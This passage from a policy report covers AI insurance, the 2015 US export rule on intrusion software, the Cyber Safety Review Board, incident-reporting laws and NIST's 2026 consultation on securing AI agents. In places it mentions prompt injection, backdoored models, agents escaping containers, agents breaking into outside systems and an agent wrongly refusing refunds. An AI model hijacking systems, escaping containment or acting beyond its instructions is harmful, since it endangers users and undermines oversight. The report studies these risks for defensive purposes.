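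A mutual blurs that separation, because the developers would own the insurer. They could agree on lax standards, or on requirements that a new rival could not afford, which is the sort of regulation Stigler expected industries to seek. There would also be only a few developers, all competing, so each would be showing its failures to its closest rivals. The nuclear institute runs peer review among companies that mostly don't compete with one another, and it keeps its plant evaluations private.

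Funding is another problem. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance cannot handle the most extreme AI risks and suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. A small mutual would also struggle to cover these risks, since one disaster could damage several members at once and exhaust its funds. The largest developers may prefer to cover ordinary losses themselves, so the scheme might need a legal mandate.

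Trout, Kvist and Dattani, too, have a stake in their proposal. MATS, a research training program, lists Trout as a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that Kvist and Dattani helped found. They know the market and could profit from its growth.

How much regulators learned from the mutual would depend largely on whether they could read its incident reviews. The anesthesiologists published what they learned from closed claims, so hospitals and state officials who had never seen a claim file could use it. If the mutual shared its reviews only with members, developers would learn from them but officials would know no more than before.

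Even an open one would miss many failures, because people rarely sue over small losses. Families sue over a death in the operating room, but the furniture shop's agent could wrongly refuse hundreds of refunds without producing a single insurance claim.

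## Security researchers and the export rule on intrusion software

When a US agency proposes a rule, anyone can submit objections. In 2015, security researchers and technology companies used this process to stop a proposed Commerce Department rule on exporting hacking tools. The rule would have required licenses for much of their ordinary work. Their objections later led to changes in the international agreement behind it.

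### How notice and comment works

An agency first publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the law that authorizes it. Agencies typically accept comments for at least 30 days, and most arrive through Regulations.gov. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the agency publishes its responses to the comments with the final rule, which usually cannot take effect for another 30 days. The White House reviews significant rules before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version.

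People harmed by a rule can challenge it in court, and judges may strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored a serious objection. The Supreme Court considered such a challenge in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The EPA had planned to cut ozone pollution in 23 states and had chosen the most cost-effective measures on the assumption that all 23 would take part. Commenters warned that the calculation could change if some states dropped out. The EPA responded with a clause that kept the plan in force in whichever states remained. Litigation then removed 12 states, which accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and industry groups that had sued, because the EPA had offered "no reasoned response" to the concern.

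Agencies can skip notice and comment for guidance, for military and foreign affairs, and when the procedure would be impracticable. They often invite comments on such rules anyway, but they do not always respond, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*. The Commerce Department treated its 2015 rule as a matter of foreign affairs, so the law did not require it to consult security researchers.

### A control meant for spyware companies

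The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 41 states that agree on which weapons and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, they should control. They change the list by consensus, and each government then writes the changes into its own law. In December 2013 they added tools for what they called intrusion software. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016) that the intended targets included the commercial hacking products of Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma/FinFisher in Germany and Vupen in France.

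To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or divert a program from its "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside.

The states controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and unpublished technical knowledge for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled because anyone with an infected computer might "export" it by forwarding an email.

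Commerce normally adopts Wassenaar changes without proposing them first, according to the Export Law Blog. Wolf said that while drafting this rule, officials began to worry that it covered much more than they or their advisory committees had understood. Those committees included private-sector experts but had not caught the problem before the United States agreed to the text. The department therefore took what Wolf called the "unprecedented step" of publishing a proposal and asking for comments.

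Researchers had already tried to warn the Commerce Department about the control's broad scope. When the department called for comments in 2014, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, signed a submission on the subject by Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College. EFF (2015) concluded that the department had not fully digested the comments it received. Some of Commerce officials' later concerns may have come from those comments, but the text they proposed was still broad.

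### What the proposal covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on May 20, 2015. It required a license to send the controlled items to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The bureau would normally refuse licenses for products that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws not yet publicly known, or "rootkits", which hide inside a system and alter how it works. It could also demand parts of an applicant's source code. The bureau said it did not know what impact the rule would have and asked the public, among other things, whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research and, if so, how.

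The definition caused trouble because it described what software does but not who uses it or why. Companies hire testers to break into their own networks, and the testers' tools have to evade detection and defeat protections just as an attacker's do.

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in the software that controls a German company's industrial pumps, and writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it. On Windows, such a proof of concept typically opens the calculator, which is harmless but shows that an attacker could open something worse. The program still meets the definition of intrusion software, because it gets past the machine's protections and makes the machine run instructions supplied from outside.

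While the comment period was open, the bureau published answers to common questions, which Bratus (2015) quoted in his comment. Under those answers, the researcher could email her program to the German company without a license, because the rule did not control intrusion software itself. But the company would also want to know how she had defeated the protections, so that it could find related flaws. She needed no license to send that explanation on the understanding that it would become public. She might need one if the company wanted the explanation kept private because it could not quickly repair pumps already in use.

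The rule would therefore have been most burdensome for flaws that were too dangerous to publish. Bratus pointed out that a company given only the program might block that program and leave the underlying flaw in place. The bureau promised favorable treatment for exports to some established foreign partners that had a contract with the American company, but a researcher who reports a flaw to a stranger has no such contract.

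### The comments

The bureau had received more than 260 comments by the end of the 60-day period, "virtually all of them negative", Wolf told Congress. Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, opposed the rule alongside Cisco and Google, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. Rapid7 (2015), a security company that also commented, welcomed the number of individual researchers who had taken part and praised the bureau for engaging with them.

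Wolf sorted the objections into three groups. Some commenters said the definition was technically flawed because it covered products that repair or protect computers. Others said it would impose needless licensing on companies that test their clients' networks. A third group feared it would harm research, which depends on quick exchanges with experts around the world. Many of these experts are self-taught, and a company may never have heard of them until they report a flaw.

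The most useful comments gave examples that officials could check. The bureau had said it knew of no defensive products the rule would cover except tools for testing networks, and had asked to hear of others. Bratus listed several. A malware sandbox is a sealed environment where analysts run captured malicious software to see what it does, so its makers design it specially to communicate with intrusion software. Cisco had recently released a tool that attacked a piece of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment) so that victims could recover their files. BlackIce, an early firewall for Windows, had installed itself by patching the core of the operating system, much as an attacker might.

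Bratus also quoted an example from Iván Arce, a cofounder of Core Security, in which a foreign subsidiary wants to check its 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. Its American headquarters owns a suitable testing tool but would need a license to send it abroad. Attackers could use the flaw during the days or weeks the license might take.

Privacy International (2018), a campaign group, criticized the control but supported its aim. It wanted to add controls based on who would use a product and for what, and to give researchers more certainty. It also asked for a new proposal and another chance to comment.

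### From withdrawal to a new rule

On July 29, nine days after the comment period closed, Commerce said it would revise the rule, The Washington Times (2015) reported. In December more than a quarter of the House of Representatives signed a letter asking the White House to revise the rule and, if necessary, renegotiate the listing, according to Defense Daily's *White House to Renegotiate Wassenaar Cyber Intrusion Export Controls* (2016). Wolf told Congress in January 2016 that the only decision officials had made was not to finalize the rule as proposed.

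Much of the faulty wording came from the Wassenaar text, so Commerce could not remove it alone. The administration went back to the other member states, and talks in 2016 and 2017 produced three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) describes. The first limited the control on tools to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase than the earlier one about operating or communicating with it. The second exempted products limited to basic software updates. The third exempted technical knowledge exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Under the new definitions, vulnerability disclosure includes analyzing a flaw with whoever is responsible for fixing it, so the Boston researcher could send the German company her full explanation.

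The United States adopted the new text in October 2021 and added a license exception that covers most other exports of these tools, with restrictions on some governments and countries. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission from the system's owner. This is close to the approach Privacy International had recommended.

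This time the bureau received only 12 comments, which it answered one by one in the Federal Register (2022). It agreed that its definition of a government user was vague and added a list of examples. It also simplified a passage whose double negatives had confused several people. It refused to drop a requirement that may force companies to check whether a researcher is working for a restricted government. Some commenters thought the disclosure exemption was too narrow because researchers also share information that is not about fixing a particular flaw. The bureau replied that much of this sharing needed no license and promised clearer guidance.

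One commenter called the bureau's figure for compliance costs, $2,520 a year, a gross underestimate. The bureau had multiplied 170 additional license applications by about half an hour each, at $30 an hour. The commenter was probably right, because the figure left out the time a company spends working out whether it needs a license. But nobody had submitted data or another estimate, and the bureau kept its own.

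The new rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. EU countries had applied the 2013 controls since the start of 2015. Encryption rules already covered many of the American products, but the United States went years without the specific control it had agreed to place on spyware tools.

### Why the agency listened

Commenters on the export rule had an exact text to work with, which a request for information, such as the one the US government issued on AI agents in 2026, does not provide. If a regulator proposed that an agent must hand the conversation to a person whenever a lookup fails, the furniture shop's engineer could check that rule against last month's logs. The engineer might find that it would have stopped thousands of harmless conversations in which a second attempt worked.

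The commenters' central claim was also easy to verify. A single useful product that meets a definition by accident shows that the definition is too broad, no matter who points it out or what they sell. Claims about cost are harder to verify with a single example, which may be why the complaint about the $2,520 failed.

Large companies and independent researchers wanted the same thing, and so did many officials. Wolf said that government agencies responsible for cybersecurity had reacted as negatively as industry had. The agencies bought or used the same tools, so they could judge the claims from their own experience. Companies got much of what they wanted, but this was not regulatory capture by Wei and colleagues' definition, because it is hard to see how the public would have gained from requiring licenses for routine repairs.

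The bureau was under little legal pressure to answer. Since 2018 Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment and from the usual court review, under the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), so nobody could have forced a reply with an argument like the one in the ozone case. The bureau answered because its own staff had doubts, other agencies shared them and many members of Congress were watching. Researchers who found a flaw in a rule that officials liked would have had much less leverage.

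Individuals who comment have little protection. In 2021 the bureau asked people who filed through the website to use their own names, and it posted their submissions publicly. Companies could ask it to withhold confidential business information. An engineer who disagreed with an employer's comment would have had to say so publicly.

### Who is usually heard

Research on other rules suggests that having businesses as allies helped the security researchers. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not, and business influence grew with businesses' share of the commenters. This does not prove favoritism, because businesses may send more of the operational detail that agencies need.

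*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) found a similar pattern in White House reviews of more than 1,500 rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The help from Congress in 2015 may not have been typical either. *Policy Influence* found that coalitions do better when they mobilize more legislators, but legislators side disproportionately with private interests such as businesses.

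Much of the influence on a rule comes before the agency publishes a proposal. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined EPA standards for toxic air pollution before the proposal, during the comment period and after the final rule. The study covered 90 rulemakings, according to Jotwell. Before the proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal communications with the agency per rule, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. Wagner's preliminary count of industry's contacts was even higher, but the imbalance was very large in both counts.

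The equivalent early stage for the intrusion rule was the Wassenaar negotiation of 2012 and 2013. Practitioners might have spotted the problem then and fixed it with a few words. By the time they saw an American proposal, 41 governments had agreed to the text, and changing it took until the end of 2017.

Courts rarely correct such imbalances. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner found that judges had reviewed only 8 percent of the same 90 air pollution rules. Agencies may still be careful when they expect a lawsuit, but they have little reason to expect one from a group that can't afford to sue.

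*When Will They Listen*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies changed the text more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer wording, but agreed to substantive requests much less often. The bureau responded similarly to the 12 comments on the 2021 export rule. It mostly clarified its text and left the requirements alone.

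### Mass comments and AI

Campaign groups often ask supporters to send an agency the same letter. *Public Pressure* found that these campaigns concentrate on a small share of policies. When the White House budget office proposed new instructions for cost-benefit analysis in 2023, it received nearly 4,500 comments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) set aside the form letters, which generally gave opinions without substantive information, and analyzed the 182 unique comments available to it.

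Commentators disagree about whether officials should give any weight to the rest. Farina (2013) and colleagues at Cornell argue that preferences of this kind may be good enough for elections but not for rulemaking, whose legitimacy depends on reasoned deliberation. Halpern (2014), in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, cites evidence that a financial regulator's final rules did reflect organized public comments, and considers this good overall. Both positions can be right, since an agency may be able to judge from the number of letters how much people care about a question of values, but not whether a malware sandbox meets the definition of a controlled product.

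AI makes it harder to separate campaigns from independent comments. A language model can word each of a thousand letters differently, so a search for duplicates would no longer find them. It can also produce long, technical-looking comments at almost no cost, and staff would have to read each one to learn whether it raised a significant point. That would worsen the overload that Wagner called filter failure, and groups with little money could cause it too.

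Agencies could ask commenters for evidence that is quick to check, such as a named product that a definition wrongly covers or a log of a case where a proposed rule would have caused harm. Rejecting comments because AI helped write them would be a poor remedy, since a correct counterexample is just as useful whoever drafted it.

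## A review board of officials and industry experts: the US Cyber Safety Review Board

After a major hack, outsiders usually have only the company's own account of what went wrong. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board so that officials and industry experts could study such events together and publish the lessons. The board completed three inquiries between 2022 and 2024, and the last one sharply criticized Microsoft, which much of the government relies on for email. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed the members in January 2025 and has not replaced them.

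### Who sat on the board and how it worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, in Executive Order 14028. A few months earlier, the government had discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through a tampered update to software from the company SolarWinds. The first members took their seats in February 2022. There were 15 of them, from government and the private sector, according to HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene Software Ecosystem Recommendations*. Robert Silvers, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, was the chair, and Heather Adkins, a vice president for security engineering at Google, was the deputy chair.

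SC Media's *DHS establishes review board for cyber incidents affecting the federal government* also names the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, an executive from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. Moussouris had earlier helped American negotiators fix the Wassenaar text on intrusion software.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian networks, appointed the members. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains the rules. Company experts served in a personal capacity, as temporary government employees who had to disclose their finances. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could choose which incidents the board reviewed. The secretary and the director considered how severe an incident was and whether others had already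 analyzed it publicly. DHS also exempted the board from the 1972 Act that makes the FDA's committees meet in public, so outsiders saw only the finished reports.

The board could not compel anyone to give evidence. About 100 companies and other organizations voluntarily helped with its first two inquiries. The Biden administration supported a bill that would have given the board a limited power to issue subpoenas, legally binding demands for evidence. Only the federal members would have voted on using it, so no company expert could have helped force a competitor to hand over documents. Congress did not pass the bill.

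### Log4j and Lapsus$

Log4j is free software that other programs use to keep logs. In late 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Thousands of products contained Log4j, and many companies did not know which of theirs did. The board published its findings in July 2022. It called the flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unrepaired copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, according to The Record's *First Cyber Safety Review Board report*. It also found that the damage so far was smaller than people had feared.

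The second inquiry, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who extorted large companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024), the hackers often used access to one victim's network to get into another's. They also used SIM swaps, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's login codes. The board urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to act against these swaps.

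CISA lists several "notable impacts" of the two reports, but some of them show only that the board's warnings were accurate. Log4j was still a top target for attackers in 2023, as the board had predicted. That year, attackers used techniques like those of Lapsus$ against the casino companies Caesars and MGM, which suggests that the board's warning had not reached everyone in time.

The FCC's rules against SIM swaps, adopted in November 2023, are better evidence. The FCC's chair said the agency was adopting the board's recommendation. But the FCC had proposed such rules two years earlier, so the board probably strengthened a rule that was already in progress.

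### The Microsoft inquiry

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into mailboxes on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The victims included senior American and British officials, according to Lawfare. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department detected the break-in, which Microsoft had missed, because the department paid for extra logs and its analysts had written an alert that flagged unusual access to mail.

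*US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces the main conclusions of the board's April 2024 report. The board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul. It based this on a series of avoidable errors, and also found that other cloud companies had security controls Microsoft lacked.

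The board also pressed Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the text only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. Without the inquiry, customers might still believe the original account. Neither the board nor Microsoft learned how the theft happened. Microsoft no longer had logs that could settle the question, so even a subpoena could not have produced them.

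A board with industry members can therefore criticize a dominant supplier, but the circumstances helped. Federal agencies were among the victims, one of them had its own logs, and Microsoft chose to cooperate. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes that the company had suffered other serious breaches, including one that became public during the inquiry. Being seen to refuse questions would therefore have hurt Microsoft. A company whose failure harmed only private customers would have been under less pressure to answer.

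The board had no power to make Microsoft change anything, but in May 2024 the company said it would tie part of its top executives' pay to security goals. In June its president, Brad Smith, told the House Homeland Security Committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. It is hard to say how much safer its products became as a result.

### Rivals, recusals and unexamined incidents

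Microsoft could have objected that its competitors were judging it. Google sells rival email and cloud services, and Palo Alto Networks sells rival security products. The board's rules addressed this through recusal, which keeps a member with a conflict of interest out of an inquiry. CISA's examples of conflicts included reviews of products made by a member's employer or its competitors, and career ethics lawyers at DHS decided on recusals. For the Microsoft inquiry, Dmitri Alperovitch replaced Adkins as deputy chair. He had cofounded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, and left it in 2020.

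Recusal deprives the board of expertise, because the people who best understand how to run a large cloud service mostly work for the few companies that run one. It also doesn't correct for bias in competitors' evidence. The other cloud companies had a reason to describe their own security generously when the board compared them with Microsoft. But Microsoft accepted the facts about forged tokens, missing controls and an uncorrected statement, which it could have contested.

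In 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote that the board had "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest" and asked DHS to review its structure before appointing anyone new (Hanson, 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*). The recusal rules make that claim too strong, though DHS was checking a board it had created.

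The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Biden's order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but the White House and DHS assigned it Log4j instead, and it never examined SolarWinds. CISA says the two considered Log4j the most important first use of the board's expertise. But an inquiry into SolarWinds would have had to examine the government's own defenses, including those of DHS, which was a victim of the hack.

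Members also had full-time jobs elsewhere, and the board took 26 months to finish three inquiries. In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), the board asked for the structure, authority and resources it needed to be "built to last".

### How the National Transportation Safety Board differs

The board was modeled on the NTSB, which investigated the Potomac collision. Congress created the NTSB and in 1974 separated it from the Department of Transportation so that it could criticize the department's regulators. Its five members serve full time for fixed terms and have several hundred staff. It can issue subpoenas and is responsible for investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, so no official can quietly keep it from investigating one.

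The NTSB also uses industry knowledge. It lets the manufacturer, the airline and the unions help gather facts because they know the airplane, but its own staff write the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. On the cyber board, company experts helped make the judgments. This gave the government expertise that its own staff might have lacked, but it also left every inquiry open to the complaint that these experts were judging their companies' rivals.

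The law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. Companies that helped the cyber board had no such legal protection. The Department of Transportation must also reply to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days, but nobody had to reply to the cyber board's.

Legal independence does not fully protect a board either. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for misconduct or neglect, yet President Trump dismissed board member Alvin Brown in May 2025 without giving a reason. The NTSB kept working because its other members and staff remained.

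### The dismissal in January 2025

In late 2024 the cyber board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign against American telecommunications networks. DHS dismissed the board's members as the new administration took office, saying it wanted to cut costs. In a letter cited by Hanson, Senator Mark Warner and three other Democrats wrote that the inquiry "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025". The board never published a report on the campaign.

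Officials could dismiss the cyber board's members in a day, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee five months later. The vaccine committee's supporters could at least sue under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The cyber board's members had few grounds to sue, because the board rested on an executive order and DHS had exempted it from that Act.

The gap became obvious over six days in November 2026. Microsoft's email failed worldwide, the FAA stopped departures at every US airport, a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several banks, and the National Security Agency lost a classified network. Officials linked none of the failures to hackers. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage, and the FAA was investigating alongside L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a router at one of the suspect sites. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026), by a lawyer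 and former DHS official, called such explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate. The government also had no national cyber director, and CISA had been without a permanent head since January 2025.

The old board might not have helped. Its three completed inquiries all concerned hackers or a flaw that hackers could use. None dealt with an accidental outage, though its charter allowed it to investigate one because it defined a significant incident by the harm done. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that software "doesn't have to be hacked to cause harm". The furniture shop's agent, for example, refused valid refunds without any attacker.

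### Bills to replace the board

Congress has two proposals for a successor. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced one in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board much like the NTSB. The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would have technical staff and could subpoena witnesses. It would also study near misses and would not assign legal fault. These provisions would settle most of the objections to the old board, but its hack investigations would be limited to those affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure.

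In November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The act has support from both parties, which Markey's bill lacked when he introduced it. But a board inside CISA would have trouble criticizing CISA. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation because of the same problem. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the government's own AI agents. Markey's bill and the ROOT CAUSE Act both went to committee, and they will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. For now, the Cyber Safety Review Board has no replacement.

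### The 2022 act that would require reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 was meant to make sure that the government learns of the incidents it may need to investigate. Once its rule takes effect, companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to the SolarWinds hack and the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which showed how little the government learned from voluntary reports.

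CIRCIA gives companies some protection in return for reporting. Regulators generally may not punish a company based on what it reports under the act, and the public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests. If a company fails to report, CISA can subpoena it. These protections and powers are stronger than the review board's. But the act excludes events that only threatened a system without harming it, so it would not cover most near misses.

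Four years after Congress passed the act, the duty to report has not begun. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for finishing it. Many commenters wanted it to cover fewer companies, cost less and match other federal reporting rules more closely. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

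The text under review is secret, but anyone can request a meeting about it. A post by the law firm Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, encouraged businesses to do so quickly and suggested they discuss the rule's scope, deadlines and cost. Haeder and Yackee found that business groups have an advantage at this stage. A security researcher without a lawyer in Washington is unlikely to know when to ask for a meeting.

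### The 2015 act that protects sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. A company that finds a malicious program on its network can send the program's technical traces to the government or to other companies, including competitors, without risking a lawsuit or an antitrust case. Without this protection, its lawyers might advise it to stay silent. The act does not address whether an employer may punish an engineer who shares information without permission.

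The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has revived it through short-term funding bills, the latest of which extends it to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Most of the lawmakers involved want to renew it for about ten years, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not allow a long renewal without an amendment barring the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

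In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They planned to attach a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

The uncertainty has done less damage than the groups' warnings might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence, told Mollenkamp that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. He also wanted Congress to expand the act's definitions to include AI threats such as attempts to copy a model by training another on its outputs, though he believed the existing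 wording could cover much of what AI requires.

The White House's AI task force discussed a similar protection on November 12, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). Its members considered how to let banks, energy firms and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

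## Asking the public about AI agents: the US consultation of 2026

The security researchers who stopped the 2015 export rule were responding to a draft, but in January 2026 the US government asked the public for advice on securing AI agents before it had written one. The request came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidelines but does not regulate companies. In October, NIST and two security agencies published guidance on agents that act outside their instructions. Documents from the months between show how much of that guidance the public's answers can explain.

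### What CAISI asked

NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* on January 8, 2026, and accepted comments until March 9. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own systems, but not ordinary chatbots or criminals' use of agents for cyberattacks. It listed three sources of risk: attackers feeding an agent data that hijacks it, backdoors hidden in the model, and models that nobody has tampered with doing damage by pursuing a goal in a way their makers did not intend.

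The questions fell into five groups:

- what threats agents face that ordinary software does not
- which practices protect agents, and how mature those practices are
- how to assess the security of a particular agent
- how to limit and monitor the places where agents act, and how to undo their unwanted actions
- what help from government and what research would be most useful

One question in the second group asked whether existing cybersecurity practices might be unsuitable for agents.

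Anyone could reply, though CAISI particularly invited developers, deployers and computer security researchers, and asked them for concrete examples and case studies. It took comments only through a public website, would post them without redaction, and warned people to leave out anything confidential. The furniture shop's engineer could therefore have described the Monday failures only in public, and probably without the logs. NIST promised to consider every relevant comment but said only that the responses "may inform" its work.

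### Who replied

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), published by the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is the fullest public guide to the replies. Wallsten and Lam counted over 80 substantive comments and linked to filings from 71 organizations. Thirty-nine are companies and 12 are industry associations, including the Frontier Model Forum. Five are universities or research centers within them, including the MIT team that submitted the *2025 AI Agent Index*. One is a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. The other 14 are mainly think tanks, standards bodies, coalitions and small technical projects. No private individual appears by name.

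Wallsten and Lam list only some of the submissions. They omit the *NIST RFI Response* from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and a filing from two industry coalitions that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes. The highest docket number on the list is 535, so NIST may have received several hundred submissions, though the numbering can include duplicates and NIST's own documents. Individuals may well have sent many of the rest. Companies and their associations made up more than 70 percent of the filers that Wallsten and Lam chose to list, but this is weak evidence of their share of the whole docket.

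### What the filings recommended

Most filers wanted NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. They largely agreed that the worst threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, as in the EchoLeak email. Two think tanks cited attacks that got past models' defenses more than 90 percent of the time. Several filers, including the search company Perplexity and the security company CrowdStrike, therefore wanted at least one control outside the model that applies the same rule every time.

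Some of the advice was specific enough for NIST to check. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, argued for running agents in separate virtual machines. Containers, the usual alternative, share the core of the host's operating system, so an agent that breaks out of one could reach everything else on the machine. Docusign, which handles electronic contracts, warned of an agent renewing a $1 million contract without a human checkpoint. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work at least 99.9 percent of the time, a standard today's agents do not meet.

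In May, NIST published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back adoption. Commenters also agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

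NIST published an overview although the law did not require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had gone further with its 2021 export rule, accepting or rejecting commenters' points and giving its reasons. But the Bureau had a rule to defend, while NIST had nothing yet to revise.

### The workshop on incidents

On May 14 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports more than 400 attendees from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. The speakers on NIST's agenda included incident responders from Amazon's cloud business and CrowdStrike, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, and the head of the AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm. Participants also worked in small groups on how to respond when AI systems malfunction or people misuse them.

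The workshop grew out of the AI Action Plan of July 2025 as well as the filings. In that plan, the administration had told NIST to work with industry on bringing AI into incident response standards, and Raunak and Cihon (2026) reminded the participants of this in their opening slides, *AI Incident Management*. Cihon had also been the contact for the January request and had co-written the overview, so at least one official followed the subject from the questions to the workshop.

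Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. The AI system is the object of an incident when someone attacks it, for instance by stealing the model or poisoning its data, and the subject when its use or malfunction causes harm. The second category was very broad, covering both a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon and a model that invents facts.

NIST announced its workshop report, NIST IR 8621, on November 2, more than two weeks after it published the guidance. People who had not attended therefore could not compare the discussion with the guidance while officials were writing it.

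### The October guidance

By October the administration was calling AI "super intelligence", or SI, and CAISI had become CAISSI. On October 16 CAISSI, which is part of NIST, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The voluntary guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

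| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
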